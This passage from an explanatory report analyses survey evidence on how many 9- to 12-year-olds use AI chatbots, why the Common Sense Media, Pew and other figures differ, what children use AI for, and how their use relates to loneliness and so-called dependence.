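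The respondents' age is not a reason to dismiss the survey either. Many questionnaires rely on parents to answer for younger children, but an established quality-of-life questionnaire for children with cerebral palsy has a version that children complete themselves from age 9, the youngest age in the census. Children can also help researchers find bad questions before a survey starts. In *Young children (6–7 years) can meaningfully participate in cognitive interviews*, British children with various health conditions explained how they understood questions about their health, and all but one of the discussions of individual questions gave the researchers the information they needed.

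SSRS did this kind of testing before it began the survey for the June AI census. It interviewed six people aged 9 to 17, whom it found through friends and family, and then reworded some questions and answer options. Six is few for such a wide age range, and children with a personal connection to the project may be better than average at answering surveys. A larger test with 9- and 10-year-olds would have been more reassuring, since they are the most likely to misread a question.

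The October results are also evidence that the children took the questions seriously. If many had clicked at random, the shares would have been similar at every age, somewhere near half. Instead, reported use rose from 36 percent at age 9 to 73 percent at age 13, with 11-year-olds about halfway between. Under-reporting by the youngest could explain part of that increase, if they worry more than 13-year-olds about what a parent will say. It could explain all of the increase only if half of the 9-year-olds who had used AI denied it and all the 13-year-olds told the truth.

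## Why other surveys give higher or lower figures

Common Sense Media's June AI census found that 58 percent of American 9- to 12-year-olds surveyed in March 2026 said they had used an AI chatbot, and that 81 percent had used AI of some kind. Its October census put a similar chatbot question to a new sample about five weeks after the March survey, and the share was about 49 percent.

Parents give a far lower figure. In May 2025, 8 percent of parents of 5- to 12-year-olds told Pew Research Center that their child used chatbots (*11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*). Figures for teenagers also vary. Pew found that 64 percent used chatbots in the autumn of 2025, but *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72 percent had used AI companions by that spring. Companions are one kind of chatbot, so the companion figure should be the smaller one.

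| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | April to May 2025 | 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, younger children | 13 to 26 May 2025 | Parents of a child aged 5 to 12 | Child ever uses a chatbot, as far as the parent knows | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, teens | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 | Ever uses a chatbot | 64% |
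| Pew Research Center, parents of those teens | Same dates | 1,458 parents | Teen ever uses a chatbot, as far as the parent knows | 51% |
| Common Sense Media, June AI census | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, about 600 of them tweens | Ever used a chatbot, or any AI | Tweens: 58% chatbots, 81% any AI |
| Common Sense Media, October census | 29 April to 11 May 2026 | 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, probably about 540 of them tweens | Ever used AI in free time | Tweens: 49%; teens: 77% |

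### The nine-point gap between the two censuses

Two samples from the same population will almost never give identical results. The standard error of the difference measures how far apart chance tends to put them. For two surveys with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, sample sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the same design effect (deff), it is

standard error = √(deff × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂])

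With the June survey's design effect of 1.77 for both, the result is

√(1.77 × [0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 600 + 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 540]) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the real difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. If the two surveys had measured exactly the same thing, chance would produce a gap of nine points or more only about one time in 50.

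Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the gap. If weighting reduced both surveys' precision more than assumed here, giving each a design effect of 2.5, the interval would just reach zero. Growth in AI use can't explain the gap, because the later survey has the lower figure.

The October census covered only free time, which probably explains much of the difference. In June, 91 percent of the tweens who used AI had used it for fun at least once. The other 9 percent, or about 7 percent of all tweens, are the most likely to say they never use AI in their free time. If all of them had used chatbots, leaving them out would lower the June figure from 58 to 51 percent. If about 72 percent of them had, the same rate as among other tweens who use AI, the figure would fall to 53 percent. In both cases, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

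This explanation works less well for teenagers. The June figures were 71 percent for ages 13 to 15 and 77 percent for ages 16 and 17, which average to about 73 percent for all teens. The October figure was 77 percent, even though leaving out schoolwork should have lowered it. The gap between tweens and teens was about 15 points in June and 28 in October. That 13-point discrepancy has a standard error of about 5, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. The discrepancy is smaller if the correct October figure for teens is Mann's "nearly three-quarters" instead of 77 percent.

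Some of the difference could come from how the surveys introduced AI. The June chatbot question named ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot, whereas AI was one of many subjects in the October census. A 9-year-old who doesn't know the word "chatbot" may well recognize "Gemini", but few 16-year-olds would need that help. If prompts matter most to the youngest children, the June survey would find more users than the census among tweens and about the same number among teens, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

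The 58 percent figure is better for how many tweens have ever used a chatbot for any purpose, and the 49 percent figure is better for how many have chosen to use AI outside schoolwork.

### A mislabelled chart

An error in the June report could lead a careful reader to think the two censuses agree. The chart of the kinds of AI children have used gives its base as the 1,032 children who use AI, but the text beside it describes the same percentages as shares of all 9- to 17-year-olds.

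If the chart's label were right, the 58 percent would be a share of the 81 percent of tweens who use AI. That would mean 47 percent of all tweens had used a chatbot, only two points below the October figure of 49 percent.

The counts in Common Sense Media's report show that the text is right. A later chart gives the number of children who had used chatbots as 823:

- 823 ÷ 1,204 (all children) = 68 percent
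- 823 ÷ 1,032 (children who use AI) = 80 percent

The published figure for ages 9 to 17 is 67 percent, so the base must be all children. The remaining one-point difference comes from weighting, because 823 is an unweighted count of interviews. An appendix table with "among all kids" in its heading should confirm the base, but it instead contains answers about how hard it would be to give up AI for a month.

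### What "any AI" adds

The 81 percent figure includes children who have used AI without looking for it. In the June survey, 67 percent of tweens had used or seen AI summaries in search results, more than had used chatbots. Thirty-six percent had used image or video generators, 31 percent AI learning tools such as Khanmigo, and 18 percent writing assistants such as Grammarly. A child may be counted in more than one of these five categories.

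The gap between 81 and 58 percent means that 23 percent of tweens had used some form of AI but never a chatbot. In her technosapiens newsletter, Nesi distinguishes purposeful use, such as asking ChatGPT for homework help, from use built into things children already do. Both kinds count toward the 81 percent, but only purposeful use is likely to count toward the other two figures.

The definition of AI use affects the figures for regular use even more. In the June survey, 44 percent of tweens used some form of AI at least weekly, while in the October census 26 percent did so in their free time. The June survey found that 17 percent used AI daily, while the October results suggest that about 9 percent used it on a given day. A child who searches the web for a school project every day could count as a daily user in the June survey and a non-user in the October census.

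Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa could raise the figures further if children counted them as AI. In Pew Research Center's survey of parents, 46 percent of parents with a child aged 8 to 10 said the child used a voice assistant, as did 53 percent of parents with a child aged 11 or 12. But only about 1 percent of the children in the June AI census named a voice assistant as the AI they used most, so this confusion doesn't seem to raise the chatbot figures much.

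*Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media's August report on schoolwork, reverses the October definition. It covers teens' use of AI at school and for homework but excludes free-time use. A teenager who uses ChatGPT only for school essays therefore counts in the August figures but not in the October ones. Adding the two figures would double-count the many teens who use AI both for schoolwork and in their free time.

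### Pew's figures for teenagers

Pew's survey did not include children under 13, but its figure for teens helps show how high Common Sense Media's figures are by comparison. Pew's figure, 64 percent, is 9 points below the June AI census and 13 points below the October census. The 95 percent intervals for these differences are about 4 to 15 points and about 8 to 18 points, so sampling error can't explain either one.

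Pew's wording would lower its figure. Pew counted teens who "ever use" a chatbot, in the present tense, while the June question was "Have you ever used...?" A 15-year-old who tried ChatGPT in eighth grade and lost interest could truthfully answer no to the first and yes to the second. Pew also skipped the question for the 5 percent of teens who had heard nothing about chatbots and reasonably counted them as non-users, although a few may have used one without knowing the word.

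Timing may also explain some of the difference. Pew finished its survey in early October 2025, more than five months before the June AI census and almost seven before the October one. Some teens will have first tried a chatbot in between. The surveys can't show how much of the difference comes from growth in use and how much from question wording, because both the dates and the wording differed.

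The figures for frequent use are closer. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 46 percent of all teens used chatbots at least several times a week, including 28 percent who used them at least daily. The October census found that 47 percent of teens used AI at least weekly in their free time. The match is partly coincidence, because Pew counted once-a-week users as "less often" and included schoolwork. Still, a teen who uses a chatbot most days will say yes however the question is worded, and the wording mainly affects the answers of people who rarely use one.

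Surveys don't always agree on daily use. In Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 42 percent of American boys and 30 percent of girls used chatbots daily, or about 36 percent overall if the sample had equal numbers of each. That is 8 points more than Pew found six months earlier.

### What parents report and what children report

Pew asked teens and their parents in the same households whether the teen used chatbots. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 64 percent of teens said they did, while 51 percent of parents said their teen did. Another 18 percent of parents said their teen did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. Because Pew asked both groups the same thing in the same households, neither timing nor sampling can explain the difference.

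Most of the 13-point gap could come from the unsure parents. If every parent who gave a definite answer was right, the unsure parents would account for the whole gap if a little over four in ten of them had a teen who used chatbots. A figure that counts only parents who say yes can therefore be too low even when parents are seldom wrong, because it leaves out the many who don't know. Only 4 percent of parents had never heard of the technology, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

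The gap for younger children is much wider. In May 2025, 7 percent of parents of children aged 8 to 10 told Pew that their child used AI chatbots, as did 15 percent of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds. Pew didn't publish a figure for ages 9 to 12, but using 7 percent for ages 9 and 10 and 15 percent for ages 11 and 12 gives about 11 percent. In the Common Sense census a year later, 49 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds said they had used AI in their free time, more than four times that estimate.

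If parents of tweens miss as much as parents of teens do, the 11 percent would become about 14 (11 × 64 ÷ 51). That leaves 35 points to explain. Several things could contribute:

- Use may have grown quickly between May 2025 and May 2026.
- Parents answered about what their child "ever uses", so many would leave out a single try at a friend's house.
- Parents may know less about use at school. In the June AI census, 47 percent of the tweens who used AI did so on a school device.
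- Tweens have more reason than teens to keep quiet, since they are under the official minimum age.
- Some children may have claimed to have used AI when they hadn't.

False claims by children can explain only a little of the difference. If only 11 percent of tweens had really used AI in 2026, more than four in ten of the rest would have had to say that they had. If children had answered that carelessly, the October results would be very unlikely to show a steady rise from age 9 to 13.

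School use is harder to rule out as a reason the figures differ. When Common Sense Media asked children what adults may not know about AI, one wrote, "They don't know that I use it in school often." School use would affect the comparison with the June figure of 58 percent more than the comparison with the October figure, which counted only use in free time.

A parent's answer mostly reflects what the parent has noticed, which may differ from what the child has done. Parents may still be the best source for a 6-year-old, but an 11- or 12-year-old probably knows better than her parents whether she has ever used a chatbot. The true figure for May 2025 was very likely well above 11 percent, but these surveys cannot establish whether it was closer to 20 or 40 percent.

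Wording also changes parents' answers. Early in 2025, 29 percent of parents with a child aged 8 or younger said the child had used AI for school-related learning, according to THE Journal's *Research* (2025), an article about another Common Sense Media survey of 1,578 parents. A few months later, Pew's figure for chatbot use at ages 5 to 7 was only 3 percent. AI for learning can include reading or maths apps that adjust their exercises to the child, and parents may think of these when they hear "AI" but not when they hear "ChatGPT or Gemini".

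### How 72 percent of teens came to have used companions

The best-known figure on young people and AI companions covers only teenagers, so it can't be applied to tweens. In Robb and Mann's survey, conducted by NORC in April and May 2025, 758 of 1,060 teens, or 72 percent, said they had used a companion. That figure covers much more than the apps many people think of as companions, such as Replika or Character.AI, where the user talks to an invented friend or partner.

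The slides for Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* include the definition of companions that the teens read. It described them as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. The examples were chatting about one's day or "anything on your mind", talking through feelings, designing a character, and role-playing with characters from shows, games or books. The definition excluded homework helpers and similar tools.

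This definition depends on what a program can be used for. ChatGPT is not a companion app, but OpenAI designed it to reply conversationally, and a teenager can tell it about a bad day at school. A teen who had done that once could answer yes, as could one who had asked a chatbot to talk like a cartoon character for five minutes. The last sentence of the definition excludes some ordinary uses, but it is hard to apply to a program that a teen uses for both homework help and conversation.

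On a narrower measure in the same survey, 33 percent of teens had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that covers friendship, emotional support, romance, role-play and practising conversations. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), gives the larger figure in its title and the smaller one further down. It also reports that over half of teens were regular users, meaning they used companions at least a few times a month.

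Pew Research Center found even lower figures a few months later, with 16 percent of teens having used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. All four figures, including the 72 and 33 percent, are shares of all teens, so a different base doesn't explain the gap. Pew asked about particular activities, whereas the 72 percent counts any use of a program that fits the description.

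| Measure, all teens aged 13 to 17 in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Have ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Have used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Have used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |

The three lower figures are better estimates of how many teenagers treat AI as a friend or confidant. The 72 percent figure measures how many have tried conversational AI for something other than plain questions and answers, and even then it is oddly higher than Pew's 64 percent, which covers chatbots of every kind.

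### Outside the United States

All the figures in the tables above are American and may not apply to children elsewhere. Children in other countries get phones at different ages, use different school software and may have different chatbots available in their language. The Digital Wellness Lab surveyed teens in several places and concluded that how young people use AI, and what they gain or risk, depends on where they live.

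Parents' limited knowledge may be more general. Common Sense Media cites two of its own 2026 studies, one of them on families across the European Union, to support its statement that many parents don't know how their teens use AI. If that is also true for younger children, surveys of European parents will underestimate use too, and a country where researchers ask parents will appear to have fewer young users than one where they ask children.

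### Why there is no trend yet

The 2021 edition of Common Sense Media's census had no questions on AI, and ChatGPT came out the year after. The share of tweens who have used a chatbot like it has presumably risen from almost zero in 2021 to about half.

A single measurement doesn't show how quickly use grew. If the rise was even over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, it would be about 14 percentage points a year. But use could just as well have risen quickly in 2023 and then levelled off, or started slowly and sped up in the past year. Each of these patterns would lead to very different expectations for 2027.

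Earlier surveys of teens don't fill the gap. Common Sense Media found in 2024 that 7 in 10 teens aged 13 to 18 had used at least one generative AI tool. In the June AI census, about 90 percent of those aged 13 to 17 had used AI in some form. The organisation warns that the figures are not strictly comparable because the ages and definitions changed. Search summaries alone could account for much of the increase. Pew has no earlier figure either, because its autumn 2025 survey was its first on how often teens use AI overall, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

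The headline figures for teens don't form a reliable trend, because the surveys didn't all ask the same question. The figures were 70 percent in 2024, 72 percent in spring 2025, 64 percent that autumn, 73 percent in March 2026 and 77 percent in May 2026. The eight-point drop in 2025 comes from comparing a broad question about companions with a narrower one about chatbots. It can't mean that teens gave up AI, because the figures count everyone who has ever used it, and that share can't fall among the same people.

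The share of tweens who have ever used a chatbot is also a poor guide to whether AI is becoming a habit, because it could keep rising for years while weekly use stayed flat. Comparing weekly use over time would be more informative, if the surveys defined AI the same way each time.

The first proper comparison could come in 2027, when Common Sense Media next runs its yearly AI survey. If each round includes about 600 tweens and has the same design effect, the chatbot figure would have to change by about eight percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 58 to 62 percent would not show that use had grown.

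## What 9- to 12-year-olds use AI for

More tweens use AI for fun than for anything else. In the June AI census, 91 percent of tweens who use AI had used it for fun at least once, while 74 percent had used it for schoolwork and the same share had used it to make things such as pictures, stories or music. The October census mainly measured how much young people use AI in their free time, so the June census is the better source on what they do with it.

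Common Sense Media asked children who used AI how often they used it for each of seven purposes. The table shows the share of these children who had ever used it for each purpose. The last column gives the tween figures as shares of all tweens, not just those who used AI.

| Purpose | AI users aged 9–12 | AI users aged 13–15 | AI users aged 16–17 | All tweens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment or fun | 91% | 84% | 91% | 74% |
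| Help with schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% | 60% |
| Making images, videos, stories, music or apps | 74% | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| Information or advice about health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 34% |
| Advice about their future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% | 29% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% | 28% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 23% |

Among the 81 percent of tweens who use AI, 29 percent have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 23 percent of all tweens (0.29 × 0.81).

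Tween users are as likely as 16- and 17-year-old users to use AI for fun and for making things. The other five uses become more common with age, and health questions rise the most, by 33 points. Older teenagers have more coursework and are closer to decisions about jobs and college, so part of the increase probably reflects their circumstances rather than a different attitude to AI.

The June survey counted search summaries as AI, so the 42 percent figure for health doesn't measure how many tweens have asked a chatbot about it. Search summaries are less likely to explain the 23 percent who discussed feelings with AI, because a discussion needs a program that replies. If all of them did so with a chatbot, they would be about 40 percent of the tweens who have ever used one.

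### Fun, pictures and homework

Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a study for the British communications regulator, gives examples of what children might mean by "fun". Researchers interviewed 17 children aged 8 to 17 at home, five of them between 9 and 12. Billy, who is 10, learned about ChatGPT when his stepdad used it to show what the family dog would look like as a human. He put the app on his own phone, and when he is bored he asks it random questions or has it write stories. Caleb, who is 9, has played guessing games with it and asks it how to make his gaming videos more popular.

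A separate diary and interview study, Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026), followed 18 children aged 8 to 17 in each of four rounds. The under-11s asked ChatGPT things like how to draw a dinosaur. The researchers chose active internet users, so the panel provides useful examples but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

Many tweens seem to make things with general-purpose chatbots. Only 36 percent of all tweens in the June survey, or about 44 percent of those who use AI, said they had used an image or video generator. Yet 74 percent of AI users had made something with AI. The others who made something must have written stories or used a program they don't think of as an image generator, as Billy's family did with ChatGPT.

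Among tweens who use AI, 91 percent of boys and 90 percent of girls used it for fun. The gap was wider among teens, at 94 percent of boys and 80 percent of girls.

Tweens use AI for schoolwork less often than teens do. Of the tweens who use AI, 39 percent use it for schoolwork at least weekly, including 12 percent who do so daily. The corresponding figures for 16- and 17-year-olds are 60 percent weekly and 30 percent daily. About 10 percent of all tweens use AI for schoolwork daily.

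"Help with schoolwork" can mean having fractions explained or having a whole worksheet done. Common Sense Media's August survey of teens, *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), separated the two. A quarter of the teens who used AI for schoolwork had used an answer from it unchanged. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for tweens, though some clearly do the same. An 11-year-old on the Ofcom panel used an app called Dola, which he had seen advertised on TikTok, to scan his homework and give him the answers. He said he didn't tell his school.

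### Health, feelings and practising conversations

The figures for personal topics count children who have done something even once. Among AI users of all ages, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, and about a third of those (13 percent of all users) did so at least weekly. If the same proportion held for tweens, about 8 percent of them would discuss their feelings with AI at least weekly. The real figure is probably lower, because tweens also use AI less regularly for schoolwork.

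The June report doesn't include details of what the children who chose "Practising conversations or social skills" had done. *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in Israel, shows one form such practice can take. In it, 28 children aged 9 to 11 joined a group chat in which two AI characters were arguing and a third coached the child to stop, think and then act. Afterwards the children reported more confidence in coping with unpleasant messages than before. Confidence straight after a session doesn't show that a child will handle a real quarrel well, and few tweens who practise conversations with ChatGPT will have a coach in the chat.

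In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 750 UK children aged 8 to 12, those with additional learning needs were significantly more likely than other children to use AI for communication and connection, according to Tes, a British education magazine.

### Whom children would ask first

Most children would still go to a person first. The June survey asked all children, including those who never use AI, whom they would ask about four subjects. For schoolwork, 14 percent of tweens would start with an AI chatbot, compared with 25 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 38 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. For questions about health or their body, the figures were 9, 11 and 19 percent.

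Common Sense Media gave no separate tween figures for the other two subjects. Across all ages, 5 percent of children would turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems, and 5 percent would do so about decisions on their future. But about 32 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at some point, so for most of them AI was an extra source of support rather than their first choice.

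The 14 percent for schoolwork may be too high, because the question offered only people, a chatbot or "no one" as answers. The August survey asked teens what they usually do first when they are stuck, and the options also included working the problem out alone (chosen by 25 percent) and searching the internet (22 percent). Only 10 percent chose an AI tool, compared with about 30 percent of teens in June. Tweens would probably choose a chatbot less often too if they had those options.

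### The devices they use

Of the tweens who use AI, 64 percent use it on their own phone, tablet or computer, 47 percent on a school device and 37 percent on a shared family device. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because many children use more than one device.

The age groups differ most in whether they use AI on their own device. The share of users who do rises from 64 percent at ages 9 to 12 to 83 percent at 13 to 15 and 94 percent at 16 and 17. The other 36 percent of tween users reach AI only through a device belonging to their family, school or someone else, which gives adults more chance to see what they are doing.

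School devices are about as important for tweens as for children of all ages, for whom the figure is 44 percent. Tweens on these devices might be using a maths tutor their teacher chose or reading a search summary while they look up volcanoes, so the figures don't show that nearly half of tween users talk to ChatGPT in class.

### Content that children felt was not meant for them

The June survey asked chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Sixteen percent of the tweens who used chatbots said yes, which is about 9 percent of all tweens. The figure was 13 percent among users aged 13 to 15 and 21 percent among those aged 16 and 17, but the samples were small enough that these differences could be due to chance.

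Each child decides what counts as unsuitable. A 9-year-old might answer yes because of a swear word, while a 16-year-old might count only far worse content. Similar percentages therefore don't mean that younger and older children saw similar things. The figure also excludes any unsuitable content that a child didn't recognise as unsuitable.

Across all ages, only 33 percent of those who had seen something like this told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Another 14 percent wouldn't say, but even if all of them had told an adult, the total would be less than half. The result is based on about 140 children, so the 33 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and there were too few tweens for a separate figure.

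### How they talk to chatbots

Children of this age often treat a chatbot as a social partner while knowing it is a program. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s, with 12 the most studied age. In eight of the studies, children did both. A child might explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favourite colour was or whether it was happy. Jayathilake and Ma see this as willing make-believe more than confusion about what is real.

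In 20 of the studies, children treated the chatbot as something like a friend, a teacher or a teammate. Many said "please" and "thank you". When it stopped working, some said it was tired, hungry or not listening.

These studies may exaggerate how personally children treat the chatbots they use at home. In 19 of the 35 studies, the chatbot had humanlike features, such as a backstory or a voice, and in others it took the form of a penguin or a friendly tree. Most studies were also short, often a single session, so the chatbot was still new to the children. A child who regularly uses ChatGPT for homework may not wonder how it feels.

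Survey evidence suggests that chatbots also feel friendly to children outside research studies. *Me Myself AI* (2025), a British report by Internet Matters, found that 35 percent of children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend. A child can describe the conversation this way without believing that the chatbot is alive.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) studied 76 somewhat younger children, aged 7 to 9, at five American elementary schools. The children designed AI versions of their own toys and then talked to them, mostly testing the toys with questions about who they were and what they knew. When a toy answered out of character, the children usually corrected it, repeated themselves or tested it again. Few went back to change the toy's settings, even though they had written them.

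### What they trust

Most of the 17 children in Ofcom's home interviews accepted AI answers without checking the sources, as they generally did with ordinary search results. The youngest still had doubts about AI. Caleb disliked playing games with ChatGPT because "robots can get mistakes", and Billy thought AI companion apps were dangerous and could take over his phone. Keeley, 10, worried that she might mistake a real video for an AI one.

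Children may also mean something different from adults when they call a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) asked 115 American pupils to build chatbots. Seventy-six pupils were 8 or 9, 24 were 10 to 13, and 15 were 14 to 18. The 8- and 9-year-olds were apparently the same children who designed the talking toys. Some of the younger pupils built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. The 10- to 13-year-olds also made their chatbots sound more certain than the 14- to 18-year-olds did.

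The groups are small, and a child who builds a joke chatbot knows where its mistakes come from. But the finding is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask children whether they trust AI. A 10-year-old could say yes and mean that ChatGPT does its job, without having thought about whether its answers are true.

Some children check whether a chatbot is accurate. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) watched 63 pupils in first grade or grades 6 to 8 use a chatbot about dinosaurs, sneakers and astronomy in spring 2023, when the technology was much weaker. Some pupils asked questions they already knew the answers to, and trusted the chatbot more when it got them right. This is a sensible first check, but a chatbot that knows the size of a *T. rex* may still be wrong about something obscure.

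### What they understand about AI

In the June survey, 68 percent of all children said they knew a little about how AI works, 21 percent a lot and 12 percent nothing. The survey then tested them with three statements. Common Sense Media published the results only for all ages combined, so the tween figures could be lower.

| Statement | True | False | Don't know | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
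| Users' messages to a chatbot may go into training or improving it | 71% | 9% | 20% | True |
| AI "can tell the difference" between true and false things | 42% | 35% | 23% | False |
| AI is responsible for the things it says | 40% | 32% | 28% | False |

Common Sense Media concluded from the last two that most children overestimate AI. The result for true and false is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer depends on what "can tell" means. Today's chatbots answer most everyday factual questions correctly and can often spot a false claim, but they also make mistakes, sometimes in completely confident wording. The statement is therefore false if "can tell" means "can always tell", but true if it means "can often tell". A child who has watched ChatGPT find the mistake in a sum has good reason to agree with it in the second sense.

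Adults also have trouble with the wording. In *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, a summary for the website ConnectSafely, Gallagher (2026) wrote that only 35 percent understand that AI cannot "reliably" tell true from false. The question the children answered did not include "reliably", though it would have been better with that word. Ozturk and colleagues gave their pupils a button that sent a chatbot's answer to a second AI model for fact-checking, which would make little sense if AI had no ability to tell true from false.

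The answers also look partly like guesses. Children who chose true or false split 55 to 45, and only 10 percent of the whole sample were sure that the statement was false. Of those who said they knew a lot about AI, 37 percent answered correctly, hardly more than the rest. The safest conclusion is that most children have no firm idea how far to rely on AI, not that they believe it is always right.

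"Responsible" is also ambiguous. An adult may take it to mean who should answer for a harmful statement, while a 9-year-old may take it to mean who said it.

### What parents and schools have told them

Fifty-three percent of tweens said a parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely, compared with 57 percent of teens. Across all ages, 59 percent of children who use AI had had such a talk, compared with 36 percent of those who don't. Parents may be responding to use they already know about, or the talk may have come first and made children more willing to try AI or to admit using it.

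Schools had told tweens less than they had told teens, especially about the rules.

| School or teacher has communicated this school year about | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to use AI for in schoolwork, and what not | 61% | 86% | 78% |
| How to use AI safely | 48% | 60% | 64% |
| How to tell whether information from AI is accurate | 42% | 58% | 58% |

These figures may overstate how many tweens have discussed AI in class. In the August survey, only 44 percent of teens said a teacher had ever discussed in class when and when not to use AI, 30 percent had discussed safety, and 26 percent had discussed accuracy. The June question was broader, since schools can also communicate through assemblies or letters home. The August survey also had teens tick topics on a list, and people tend to choose fewer items that way than when asked about each one. If the pattern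 is the same for tweens, far fewer than 42 percent have discussed in class how to check what AI tells them.

Children can also learn about AI's accuracy from a rule. Caleb remembered that his teacher had told the class not to use ChatGPT because AI makes mistakes, which could end up in their writing.

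## Whether chatbot use affects children's well-being and learning

Children who use AI every day are lonelier and slightly less happy than those who rarely or never use it, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason. Most of the evidence on tweens comes from surveys that each child answered once, which can't show whether the AI use or the loneliness came first. Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of cause, and experiments that assign AI use at random give better evidence still, but most studies of both kinds involve teenagers or adults.

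### Loneliness and happiness

In the June AI census, Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds how often they felt lonely and how happy they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. It also counted answers that it considered signs of dependence on AI.

| How often the child uses AI | Feels lonely at least some of the time | Gave at least one answer counted as dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 54% | 52% |
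| Weekly | 47% | 25% |
| Monthly | 44% | 19% |
| Less than once a month | 33% (includes children who never use AI) | 10% |

The 21-point difference in loneliness between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in happiness is small. Daily users averaged 7.9, and children who never use AI averaged 8.5. More than 80 percent of daily users rated their happiness at 7 or higher.

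Common Sense Media published these results only for all ages combined, and age probably explains part of the difference. Based on the census's figures for each age group, tweens make up about 61 percent of the children who never use AI but only about 32 percent of the daily users. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of tweens with teens, who tend to be less satisfied with their lives. If tweens scored half a point higher than teens regardless of AI use, age alone would produce a gap of about 0.15 points (0.5 × (0.61 − 0.32)), or a quarter of the 0.6-point gap found.

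Other differences between children can have the same effect. In an invented example, a quarter of children have trouble making friends, and AI has no effect on anyone. Of the children who have trouble making friends, 70 percent are lonely and 40 percent use AI daily. Of the rest, 32 percent are lonely and 20 percent use AI daily. A survey would still find that 47 percent of daily users were lonely, compared with 40 percent of children who don't use AI daily, because a larger share of the daily users have trouble making friends.

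The June results suggest that something like this happens. Among AI users who find it hard to make friends, 48 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31 percent of those who find it easy. Of the children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, 16 percent would take such problems to a chatbot before any person, compared with 2 percent of those who rated it 9 or 10. Loneliness was also already 11 points higher among monthly users than among rare users and non-users. That gap is barely larger than its margin of error. If it is real, AI is an unlikely cause, because using it a few times a month would probably not make a child lonely.

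Common Sense Media says that one survey can't show whether AI use leads to loneliness, loneliness leads to AI use, or something else contributes to both.

### What the dependence count measures

The researchers counted a child as showing a sign of dependence for any of three answers:

- It would be "very hard" or "somewhat hard" to stop using AI for a month.
- The child agrees, strongly or somewhat, that homework is difficult to start or complete without AI.
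- The child agrees, strongly or somewhat, that AI sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do.

One such answer was enough to count, and 25 percent of the tweens who use AI gave at least one. That is about 20 percent of all tweens. Among tweens who use AI, 14 percent gave exactly one, 7 percent gave two and 4 percent gave all three.

Psychologists usually mean something more serious by dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of recent research (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a pattern of lost control, distress, harm to everyday life, and continued use despite bad consequences. None of the three questions covers loss of control or continued use despite harm. A 12-year-old would count as dependent for expecting to miss making pictures with ChatGPT during a month without it, or for finding homework hard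 and liking the help.

The count is also doubtful because 10 percent of children who use AI less than once a month gave at least one of the answers, and a child can hardly depend on something she uses so rarely. Some of these children may feel that people don't understand them, or may struggle with homework, for reasons unrelated to AI. In the census, 56 percent of children who have trouble concentrating on assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45 percent of other children.

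Common Sense Media says it made the count "for descriptive purposes", and it didn't test the count against a clinical assessment. The individual answers are more informative than the total. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann, who directs the organisation's research on young people and AI, reports that 80 percent of users would not find a month without AI hard. Among daily users, 42 percent would find it hard, including 11 percent who chose "very hard". That group is the most likely to include children with a real problem, but the survey doesn't show how many are tweens.

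### Students who turn to AI when they are upset

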